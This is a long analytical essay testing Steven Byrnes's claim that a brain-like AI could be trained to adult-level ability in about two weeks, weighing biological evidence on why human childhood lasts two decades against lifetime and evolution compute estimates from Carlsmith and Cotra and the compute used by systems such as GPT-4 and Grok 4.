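The first three rows differ by a factor of about five, which is good agreement for guesses of this kind. The "many months" figure fits less well, though a gaming GPU three times faster than I assumed would narrow the gap by doing the two-week job in about 15 months. Real training runs also fall short of peak speed. If the ten H100s reached only 40% of peak, the 23 days in the second row would become 58.

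As the table also shows, the missing factor of five has to come either from learning about five times as much per hour as a child does or from using about 52 H100s, which would still be a small cluster. Ten H100s do a hundred times as much work as one gaming GPU, so if one gaming GPU runs a mind at human speed, the ten chips can deliver a hundred times as much experience. Faster steps and parallel copies can't add to that, because both use the same computing capacity.

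In 2021, Byrnes assumed 10²⁴ FLOP over 140 days, which takes the equivalent of about 83 H100s. His 2025 figures imply one-fiftieth of the computation on about an eighth of the hardware. The estimate fell to a couple of weeks entirely because he expected the learning to need less computation, so P2 matters most to the change.

### Would somebody have found the algorithm already?

Byrnes considers an objection he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that companies would have had every reason to find such a cheap and powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he offers some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Suitcase wheels are a weak example, since nobody was spending billions of dollars looking for them. His comparison with the Riemann Hypothesis is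 better. Mathematicians have long had a million-dollar prize and lasting fame to motivate them, and the eventual proof might still turn out to be short.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 draft report forecast AI progress from estimates of computation, made a sharper version of the argument. She gave only 5% weight to the idea that training would need roughly the computation of one human lifetime, partly because companies could have afforded such a run in 2019 and hadn't produced a transformative system. Byrnes replies that nobody can run an algorithm that nobody knows. That is true, but a long search that fails to find such an algorithm is still some evidence against its existence.

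The strength of this evidence depends on the price of a trial. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per H100, the 23-day run in the table would cost less than $17,000, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $830,000. Far more people can afford the first, so it is more surprising that nobody has found the algorithm if Byrnes's 2025 forecast is right than if his 2021 forecast is. But most of those people weren't working on brain-like algorithms, and a low price doesn't help someone who lacks the idea for the algorithm.

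Byrnes's best argument comes from the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units that are more or less uniform, start out random, and work in a way nobody understands. Researchers have published dozens of conflicting theories of its layers, and none has led to a useful simulation. The instructions for building the whole brain also have to fit into the genome, which at two bits per letter comes to roughly 750 megabytes. So a powerful learning algorithm exists that AI researchers haven't found, and the size of the genome limits how complicated its design can be.

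A limit of 750 megabytes still leaves room for many specialised parts, and Greenblatt thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model. The cortex proves that an adult mind can form in twenty years, but not that its algorithm would run efficiently on chips or that anyone could compress those twenty years of learning into two weeks.

This objection is more about when an artificial mind would arrive than how long it would take to mature, unless the algorithm is missing because it needs more computation than anyone has had.

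### Would it need long development?

Most technologies take years of refinement after they first work, and the first version of a new kind of AI would probably be poor. Byrnes accepts that the early work will be hard but expects most of it to come before the method attracts attention, because language models already do so much that a rival has to be very good to be noticed. He argues that any obstacle serious enough to keep the method from reaching superintelligence would already have kept it from using language and doing valuable intellectual work. He challenges critics to name an obstacle that would let the method look promising but still hold it back through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If researchers did get stuck on details, he adds, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the methods the brain uses.

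Greenblatt thinks an early version might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and that bringing this down would take a lot of research. Developers would run such a version on large clusters, perhaps combined with language models, and it would be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field took many years to develop it.

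Greenblatt's answer to the challenge is plausible, and Byrnes's earlier writing partly supports it. In 2021 Byrnes expected a brain-like algorithm to run much more efficiently than a simulated brain, but only after people had spent a few years improving the software. In 2025 he moved much of that tuning into the period when the method still seems irrelevant. Small research groups have a reason to speed up their own experiments, but it isn't clear that they would do industrial-quality engineering on a method that few people believe in. In July 2026 Byrnes added that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came from their reliance on data and computation, and so wouldn't recur with brain-like AI, but nobody can check that until a brain-like system exists.

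An inefficient first version wouldn't necessarily take long to mature. If a human lifetime takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, in line with Byrnes's estimate, a version a thousand times less efficient would need about as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 95 days. On the hardware that trained Grok 3, it would take about five days. If a lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the same hardware would need about eight and a half months. If Greenblatt's objection holds, only organisations with very large clusters could train the first adult mind, and finding an efficient version would take longer, but the run itself could still finish in weeks or months. That assumes the new algorithm would run well across so many chips, so it depends on P3.

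### Will language models get there first?

Byrnes's reply to this objection is the least supported of the three. He believes that language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He declines to argue for this, saying that people will find out "quite soon", and acknowledges that he could be wrong. His test of general ability is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. Humans have done this without help from any other species, while AI systems in 2025 were nowhere near doing it.

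Some people expect language models to discover the new method, even if the models never become adult minds themselves. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools, in the same category as programming libraries. His view has become harder to defend since he wrote it, because OpenAI says its AI research intern already carries out whole research tasks. But the intern works under human direction, so this doesn't settle whether such systems could find a fundamentally new learning algorithm. Byrnes adds that he isn't sure he would care if they did, because his subject is what happens after the discovery.

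If a language model reached adult level first, it would have taken months of pre-training and further training on enormous amounts of text, and Byrnes's two-week estimate would apply to a later kind of mind. His premises about computation and running in parallel could still be true of that later mind, but there would be less demand for it because companies would already have adult-level workers they could copy.

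## Why human childhood lasts two decades

Byrnes's first premise, P1, is that the twenty years of a human childhood set no minimum for a machine. That would be true if children take so long for reasons a machine doesn't share, such as having a body to grow, but doubtful if the learning itself can't go any faster. Biologists disagree about how much of that time is due to growth and how much to learning, and much of their evidence comes from brain scans and from children who gather their own food.

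### Feeding the brain and growing the body

Human children grow slowly even for primates. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) compares species using a formula in which yearly weight gain equals a constant times body weight to the power of 0.75. The constant is about 1 for most mammals, 0.4 for the average primate and 0.2 for hunter-gatherer children between five and ten. Up to age five, these children gain more weight per year than young chimpanzees do (2.6 kilograms against 1.6), but then they fall behind.

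Human childhood may last so long because the brain needs energy that could otherwise go to growth. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined existing PET scans, which show how fast the brain takes up glucose, with MRI scans, which show its volume. It estimated that a newborn's brain uses glucose equivalent to 52.5% of the body's resting energy in boys and 59.8% in girls, and that the share peaks in childhood at about 66% and 65%, or about 43% of all the energy the child uses in a day. Researchers had believed the share was highest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. The body grows most slowly at the age when the share peaks, and as the brain's demand declines afterwards, growth speeds up in proportion until puberty. A five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's, according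 to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014).

The two curves fit together closely, but that doesn't prove that the brain slows the body's growth, since a common developmental timetable could drive both. If the explanation is right, it explains middle childhood better than the second decade. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* notes that the brain reaches roughly adult volume at around six. The average ten-year-old forager in Kaplan's data weighs 25 kilograms, and much of the remaining time goes into growing the body.

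An artificial mind has no body competing for its energy, and its operators can install full-sized hardware on the first day. But the energy explanation for long childhoods also involves learning. In Harvard University's *Inquiry & Impact*, Kuzawa argued that growth slowed and maturity came later as humans evolved forms of childhood learning that used more energy. On that view, children stay small for so long because learning uses so much of the energy their bodies can spare each day, a limit that a data centre can avoid by buying more electricity.

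### Childhood as an investment in skill

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the long human childhood to the difficulty of adult foraging. Hunter-gatherers live on foods that are rich but hard to get, such as large game, and getting them takes strength, coordination and knowledge. Developing these means years of low productivity and late parenthood, which a long and productive adult life makes up for. In data from the Ache, Hiwi and Hadza peoples, a fifteen-year-old has eaten more than a quarter of a lifetime's food but produced less than a twentieth of a lifetime's output. Chimpanzees more or less feed themselves from weaning, and females first give birth at about 14, compared with nearly 20 for forager women.

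If this theory is right, childhood is long partly because the skills take long to learn, which is the strongest biological reason to doubt P1. But learning is hard to separate from growth, because a fifteen-year-old is both more practised and bigger than a ten-year-old. Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, pooled records on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. On average, children reached about 20% of a twenty-year-old's productivity by age five and 50% by age ten. They reached adult levels at collecting fruit by adolescence and kept improving at digging tubers and hunting into adulthood. The theory predicts this pattern, but the study's measure of skill combined knowledge with size and strength, and the researchers attribute the improvement to "an unknown combination of learning and growing".

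Attempts to separate the effects of learning from those of physical growth have found that learning matters less than the theory suggests. Pretelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hadza children who had spent time at boarding school, away from foraging, collected food as well as those who hadn't. In *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania*, Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2023) tested what children and young adults on the island knew about local plants and animals, measured their height and grip strength, and went along on 370 foraging trips. Ten-year-olds had reached about 80% of peak performance at collecting shellfish but only about 30% at trapping animals with snares. Taller children collected more shellfish. Individual knowledge didn't improve results in either activity.

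I wouldn't put much weight on the snare results, because only 31 of 724 snares caught anything. The children also foraged in groups, so a child who knew when the lowest tide was due could tell the others and would then have no visible advantage. The study does show that an individual child may not need to know everything the group knows.

Newer data, reviewed in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026), also suggest that children reach competence earlier than Kaplan and colleagues thought. In about 23,000 hunting records from 40 locations, skill peaked in the early thirties, several years earlier than the original estimate, and the Tsimane of Bolivia had acquired most of their skills by age 20. When researchers followed Hadza children on foraging trips instead of weighing only what they brought back to camp, they found that the children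 often gathered more calories in a day than an adult needs. But when Tsimane adults rated who was highly proficient at producing food, the ratings kept rising with age into the forties. So people seem to need less than twenty years to learn some adult work, but longer to reach mastery.

Human childhood may be long for reasons other than learning. Across species, age at first birth tends to rise with lifespan, and some researchers therefore regard human childhood as a by-product of long lives, since animals that are likely to survive can delay breeding with little risk of dying first. If so, the twenty years reflect mortality rates, which have nothing to do with how fast a machine could learn. The mathematical model in *A model for brain life history evolution* produced the main human life stages, and brains and bodies of roughly ancient human size, with no social interaction beyond possible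 care from a mother. But the brain in that model grows because individuals need skill to get energy. The model therefore shows that a need for skill could be enough to produce a human-like schedule, but not that this is how the human schedule evolved.

### Exploration and late wiring

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, sees childhood as a protected period for exploration. *Childhood as a Solution to Explore–Exploit Tensions* (2020) starts from the trade-off every learner faces between trying new things and using what already works. Children can explore widely because somebody else feeds them, and they use what they learned when they grow up. Gopnik compares this to simulated annealing, a search method in which a computer makes large random jumps at first and gradually smaller ones, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre solution.

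In an experiment by Gopnik, Christopher Lucas and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds and adults had to work out which objects made a machine light up. The children were better at learning the unusual rule that two objects were needed together, while adults tended to keep assuming that single objects were enough. This supports the idea that young minds hold fewer fixed expectations, but the experiment did not measure how many years of exploration a mind needs. An artificial mind would probably have to explore too. Its developers would protect it during that period by paying for a system that was not yet useful, and the length of the period would depend on how fast the system could try things and see the results.

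The brain's wiring also keeps changing well after childhood. Connections between neurons are densest at two to three years, according to the *Brain Lactate* article, or nearer five, according to Kuzawa, and the brain then removes many of them. Meanwhile, it wraps its long fibres in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals, at a high rate until about age ten. Catherine Lebel and Christian Beaulieu scanned 103 people aged 5 to 32 at least twice each, and reported in 2011 that some of the fibres linking distant regions kept changing into the twenties.

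The brain's wiring is still unfinished at twenty, but people of that age fly aircraft and raise children, so the later changes must be refinements that adult-level ability doesn't require. Some of the delay is plainly biological and wouldn't apply to a chip, whose connections run at full speed from the start. But some of it is learning. In a 2014 experiment by Ian McKenzie and colleagues, mice that couldn't make new myelin had trouble mastering a running wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. An artificial mind would need equivalent changes to its parameters, but it wouldn't have to wait for cells to grow.

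### What a newborn already has

Everything so far concerns how long a child takes from birth, but a child doesn't start from nothing, and many animals need almost no childhood. A colt walks within hours, a squirrel jumps between trees within months, and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that these animals learn so little because their genomes already specify much of their behaviour. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

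Zador explains why some species learn at all by comparing one that performs at 98% of its mature level from birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner, unless learning eventually takes the second to a higher level. Humans are the extreme case of the second strategy, but even human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth and only later learn whose faces they are.

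The size of the genome limits how much a newborn can inherit this way. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to specify each one. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10¹¹), so a full wiring list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds only 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. That is too few by a factor of about 600,000, which Zador rounds up to at least a million. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, and the brain gets the details from development and experience.

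A randomly initialised network lacks the rules a child inherits, which counts against a short forecast. Natural selection refined those rules over hundreds of millions of years, using an amount of computation that is hard to estimate, and Zador argues that training a network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. The twenty-year figure covers only childhood. A machine that started from random numbers and learned as efficiently as a child might therefore need longer than a child, unless its designers built in something equivalent to the inherited rules.

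The inherited part is small. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) imitated the genome's limit by compressing the connection strengths of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. Some of the resulting networks performed almost as well as the originals without further training. So a short description can encode a good deal of ability, at least in networks far simpler than a brain. But Shuvaev's team started from trained networks, so their result doesn't show how to find such a description without a trained network to compress.

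In his interview with Patel, Sutskever accepted that this evolutionary inheritance may explain why people are so good at seeing, hearing and moving. He remembered that as a five-year-old who loved cars he could already recognise them well enough to drive, though a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. He said language, mathematics and programming are different, especially the last two. Our ancestors didn't do them, so if people learn them quickly and reliably, the likely reason is that humans have a better way of learning.

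The argument counts against an inborn module for algebra or Python, since neither existed while the human genome was taking shape. When Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned professional mathematicians in 2016, advanced mathematics activated regions that also respond to simple numbers, and largely did not activate the language areas. Anna Ivanova and colleagues found in 2020 that reading computer code relies mainly on a network of brain regions that people use for many kinds of demanding task. People seem to learn these new skills with brain systems that existed before the skills did. The argument doesn't show that evolution contributed nothing, because a better general way of learning would itself be a product of evolution, as Zador's account allows.

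Language fits Sutskever's argument least well. People have probably talked for long enough for natural selection to have affected how they learn language, and Zador suggests that inherited circuits may help children pick up vocabulary and grammar quickly. Sutskever also conceded that human neurons might do more computation than people think. I still find a narrower claim plausible, that nobody has to rediscover a separate inherited talent for every adult profession. A developer who found the general method could use it for all of them, but might still have to supply whatever sense of space and quantity mathematics builds on.

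### Stages, sensitive periods and teachers

Some learning has to happen in order. Children in the Okavango Delta need a certain strength and coordination before they can practise cracking mongongo nuts, and people who collect honey have to learn to climb trees before they can learn to cut out the comb, as *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* explains. A mind without a body wouldn't have to wait for muscles to grow, but it would still have to learn some skills before others, such as arithmetic before algebra. Those skills have to be learned one after another, but each can be learned faster, so at any given speed-up twenty one-year stages take no longer than one unbroken twenty-year upbringing.

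*Sensitive periods* are stretches of development in which a particular experience has a much larger effect than it would later. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed in the 1960s that a kitten with one eye closed for its first months stayed nearly blind in that eye after the eye was reopened, while the same closure had little effect on an adult cat. These periods might look like evidence that a mind can't develop faster, because the brain seems to have a fixed time for each kind of learning.

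But biologists can change when a sensitive period occurs. Takao Hensch and colleagues reported in 1998 that mice with a defect in producing GABA, a chemical that quiets neurons, didn't go through the normal sensitive period for vision. Diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's effect, started it. Later work showed that the drug could also start the period early in normal mice. Animals raised in the dark enter or leave the period late, so experience affects the timing too. The age at which a sensitive period occurs therefore depends partly on chemistry that an artificial mind wouldn't have.

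Artificial networks can still have sensitive periods. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto (2019) trained image-recognition networks first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never fully caught up, even after much more training. These periods are stages of training, which pass sooner on faster hardware, so they don't set a minimum duration for an upbringing. But a mistake early in an upbringing might force a developer to start again, which would make it harder to manage with only a few full-length runs, as Byrnes hopes.

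Children also depend on other people. Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues (2017), in *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, reviewed ethnographic studies and found that young children learn largely by playing, watching and joining in, while direct teaching of complex skills such as hunting comes mostly in adolescence. Live teachers work only at human speed, as the teachers in Turing's proposal would have. Among the learning-based explanations for a long childhood, only this dependence could hold a machine to a human timetable, and only if the machine needed live human teachers for most of its upbringing. Books and recordings can replace much of that teaching, though they don't answer a learner's questions.

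### What the human schedule can bound

The biological evidence doesn't divide the twenty years neatly into growth and learning, but the time spent learning can be roughly estimated. Suppose that reaching adult level depends only on the first five years, at 12 waking hours a day, and 13 years of school, at six hours a day for 180 days a year. Together they come to about 36,000 hours, or 4.1 years without a break.

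| What counts as necessary learning | Length without breaks | Speed-up needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 years | 20 years | about 520 times |
| Early childhood and school | 4.1 years | about 107 times |
| Twice as much as early childhood and school | 8.2 years | about 214 times |

The second row is probably too low because it leaves out play, friendships, family life and most of the hours in which teenagers learn to judge other people. It also counts sleep as wasted, although sleep helps the brain store memories. Even so, removing everything that looks like waiting cuts the time only by a factor of about five. P1 can make Byrnes's two weeks easier to reach, but most of the speed-up has to come from elsewhere.

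Two decades is a convenient average of several different endpoints. Some people reach an adult standard in one field far sooner. Ruth Lawrence completed a mathematics degree at Oxford in 1985, aged 13. She was an exceptional child whose father taught her intensively, and a mathematics degree isn't the whole of adulthood, but she had an ordinary human body and her brain cells ran at ordinary speed. Self-sufficiency can take longer than two decades. According to *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage*, !Kung women in the Kalahari typically have their first child at 19 and still receive food from their families in their mid-twenties.

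Human childhood shows that twenty years are enough, though not that they are necessary, for a learner that starts with a newborn's inherited brain structure, lives among people and runs at the speed of neurons. P1 is therefore sound, but twenty years is a safe maximum only for a machine that matches the child in its starting structure, its way of learning and the quality of its experience. A machine that lacks one of these could take longer than a child, however fast its chips are.

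## The computation in a human upbringing

Byrnes's second premise, P2, is that an upbringing takes little computation. Nobody can measure this for a kind of mind that doesn't exist yet, so forecasters use the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood as a guide. They estimate this amount, called the *lifetime anchor*, by multiplying the brain's rate of computation by the length of an upbringing. Most of the uncertainty is in the rate.

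### How fast a brain computes

The usual source for the rate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the research funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting those in the only existing bridge of its kind, which gives a number that is enough, though a better design might need fewer.

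In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith explains his four methods. The one he trusts most counts signals between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Calculating a signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP in a simple model, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Calculating when each neuron fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, to add little, because they are slower, less precise or less common.

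His other methods give a wider spread:

- One method starts from a part of the brain whose work a computer can already imitate, and scales up. The visual cortex gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The retina gives anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on how much of its work the computer model covers.
- Another starts from physics. Erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain might not work by erasing bits in this way, so the limit isn't strict.
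- The last compares how fast brains and computers move information around. One such comparison suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and another 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith hadn't checked either.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. He describes these calculations as rough, and there are good reasons to agree. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to an old microprocessor that they could inspect completely, and the methods failed to explain how it processes information.

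The computation needed for learning is the part of the estimate that matters most for an upbringing, and it is among the least certain. Carlsmith includes the brain changes that make up learning and thinks they probably fit within his main range, partly because many of them are slow. If they don't, the computation in an adult's brain during familiar work would be a poor guide to the computation in a growing child's.

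Sutskever has remarked that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case the central figure could be too low. Some evidence supports this. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a single detailed neuron, and Carlsmith notes that modelling every neuron this way could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But the size of the network only shows how much computation is enough to copy the neuron, and the neuron's job may require less. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures stronger on the whole.

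### From a rate to a lifetime

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used this rate to estimate training computation. She assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting only 20 years would give 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a small difference compared with the ten-thousandfold range in the rate.

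The "TAI" in her title stands for transformative AI, which she defines as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. She thought a single model with that effect would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, so her endpoint is closer to a learner than to a trained worker.

Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough with the methods of 2020. She multiplied it by a penalty with a median of 1,000, which raised the estimate to 10²⁷, and gave four reasons:

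- Existing systems needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 had read for the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for about 10,000.
- A model that does more computation per second usually has more parameters and therefore needs more training data, so an inefficient design costs extra twice.
- Human products compare badly with natural ones, especially in the energy it takes to make them. An investigation by Paul Christiano found them roughly 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they use while running, and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in the energy needed for manufacture. Cotra thought that training a mind was more like manufacturing it.
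- Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects or language, which a machine would have to acquire in some other way.

She called the choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary and put a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, around it.

One of Cotra's two reasons for giving the lifetime anchor only 5% weight, even with the penalty, was that such a run would cost so little. For the same reason, she ruled out requirements below the 10²³ FLOP that AlphaStar used and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

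Her other reason was that the anchor didn't fit what she knew about neural networks. She expected a transformative model to have hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the trends she relied on implied that training it would take far more than a lifetime's computation. The anchor could still be right if a much smaller model were enough and could learn from tasks lasting only a few seconds, or if researchers quickly found a way to train models on much less data. She thought both unlikely.

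Cotra put most of her weight, 65% according to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, on estimates that start from the size of the brain and apply these trends. The results depend heavily on how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. She got a median of 10³¹ FLOP if that typically takes about half a minute, and 10³⁸ if it takes about a year of subjective time, as it might when the model has to learn how to learn.

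### Evolution's computation

Cotra also estimated the computation in the evolution that produced the newborn's brain. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that a typical one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which does around 10,000 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, or the computation in 10¹⁷ human lifetimes. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own calculation comes to 10⁴¹.

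This *evolution anchor* assumes that developers would have to repeat evolution's search from something like a nerve net of a few dozen cells, using methods hardly better than natural selection. Cotra thought developers could improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations and clearer signals of success. She gave about a 10% chance that the true requirement in 2020 was larger than this estimate.

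The evolutionary anchor isn't a firm upper limit, because it counts only the computation done by brains. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that animals also needed an environment to evolve in, and that simulating a suitable one could take far more computation than storing text or running a simple video game. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reviewed such criticisms and proposed estimating the total from thermodynamics.

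Evolution's search lengthens an artificial mind's upbringing only if it has to happen inside the same training run. The result of that search has to fit into a genome of 750 megabytes. If researchers can write down something equivalent, or find it through small experiments, the search counts as research time and the upbringing needs only a lifetime's computation. Zador thinks that today's training does part of what evolution did and part of what childhood does. If he is right, a run that starts from random parameters needs an amount of computation somewhere between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Those are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so this alone narrows the time very little.

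### Should the penalty be below one?

Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that a mature brain-like algorithm would need much less than 10²⁴ FLOP. His main reason is the comparison behind P2, that simulating neurons is as wasteful as simulating a pocket calculator's transistors. He gives the example of a circuit of perhaps 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round and round, like the circuits that drive rhythmic movement. A simulation has to track every neuron and connection, but one line of code that computes a sine wave could do the same job.

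Byrnes also accuses Cotra of double counting. Carlsmith's figure states the brain's work in FLOP, the unit of human-made machines, so it already includes the inefficiency of those machines. For example, on the supercomputers Byrnes had in mind, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 200 kilowatts, which is already 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human products are inefficient would give 200 megawatts and count the same disadvantage twice. A commenter pointed out that graphics processors are about 1,000 times more efficient than those supercomputers, which lowers the 200 kilowatts to about 200 watts but doesn't affect Byrnes's logic.

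The charge is fair against Cotra's comparison with manufacturing, but it doesn't remove her whole penalty. Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, and much of Cotra's penalty is for not having it. Byrnes avoids that part by assuming that researchers will find the brain's own algorithm, which would learn from about as much experience as a person does. If they find something cruder, that part of the penalty applies again. Byrnes argued in 2023 that a small team could use trial and error to work out the important inherited settings behind the abilities babies are born with, but that is an optimistic guess about a problem nobody has solved.

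The calculator comparison is also weaker than it seems, because Carlsmith doesn't count the equivalent of transistors. His main method leaves out most of a neuron's chemistry and allows only 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, so his estimate already includes part of the reduction. Byrnes later added a second comparison to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that helps show how much further reduction might be possible. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. Programs that imitated it well enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz computers, but a nearly perfect imitation ran poorly even on a 3-gigahertz machine. By clock speed, a rough measure, the good-enough version needed about eight times as much computation as the original, and the nearly perfect one about 1,000 times as much. If Carlsmith's neuron models are more like the good-enough version,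 running the algorithm directly might reduce the computation by a factor of ten or so, and a factor of 1,000 would need a different argument.

In the same 2023 post, Byrnes reaches his lower figure in steps. He prefers the low end of Carlsmith's synapse count, takes one FLOP per signal, and then removes another factor of about 100 for running the algorithm directly, adding that he is "stating this without justification". Taken literally, these steps give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, but he settles on 10¹⁴ as a cautious upper limit. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC of early 2023 could run a human-level mind at human speed. If he is badly wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with many orders of magnitude more computation.

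Byrnes's 2025 estimate for a whole upbringing, about 2 × 10²² FLOP, averages about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s over 20 years. This is near the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, so P2 can hold without an extreme estimate of the brain's computation, though it does require the brain's algorithm or one about as good.

### What real training runs have used

Training runs now use far more computation than the central estimate for a human lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of lifetimes this equals depends on the brain's rate of computation, so the table uses the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's main range.

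| System | Training computation (FLOP) | Lifetimes at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 10²³ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

These are lifetimes of computation, not experience. AlphaStar used a tenth of a lifetime's computation to play 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft, because its network did far less computation per second of play than a brain does.

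At the central estimate of the brain's computing rate, GPT-4's training used twenty lifetimes of computation, yet GPT-4 still couldn't learn a profession as a young adult does. If that estimate is right, the methods used to train it don't turn one lifetime of computation into an adult mind. That conclusion doesn't follow at the highest estimate, because GPT-4 then had only a fifth of a lifetime of computation. If neurons compute more than people think, as Sutskever suspects they may, present systems look much less wasteful.

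Progress in algorithms allows a stricter test of Cotra's version, which includes the 1,000-fold penalty. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected training efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. At that rate, each FLOP in 2025 did as much as about 240 in 2020, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is around 100 times her penalised median of 10²⁷, and ten times the 10²⁸ she reached after allowing for the failures of smaller runs. So unless one counts Grok 4 as transformative, the lifetime anchor's median was too low for neural networks of the present kind. The anchor's wide upper tail still allows for a larger requirement, but in that case the median is not much use as a guide.

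None of this tests P2 directly, because Byrnes's estimate is for an algorithm that nobody has run. But it means he can't cite the success of today's AI as support for a small number, and that his case rests almost entirely on evidence about the brain.

Even if AI and the brain used the same kind of algorithm, developers might train the AI for much longer than a childhood. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that raising an engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had suggested that for AI, the ratio of training computation to a year of work might be several hundred million. One explanation, which Byrnes reports from Carl Shulman, is that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. Byrnes doubts that this explains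 most of the gap. Cost could explain some of it, because training a small model for longer makes each later use cheaper, which benefits a developer who expects millions of users. If so, the computation used to train GPT-4 partly reflects what was profitable and overstates how much learning the task required.

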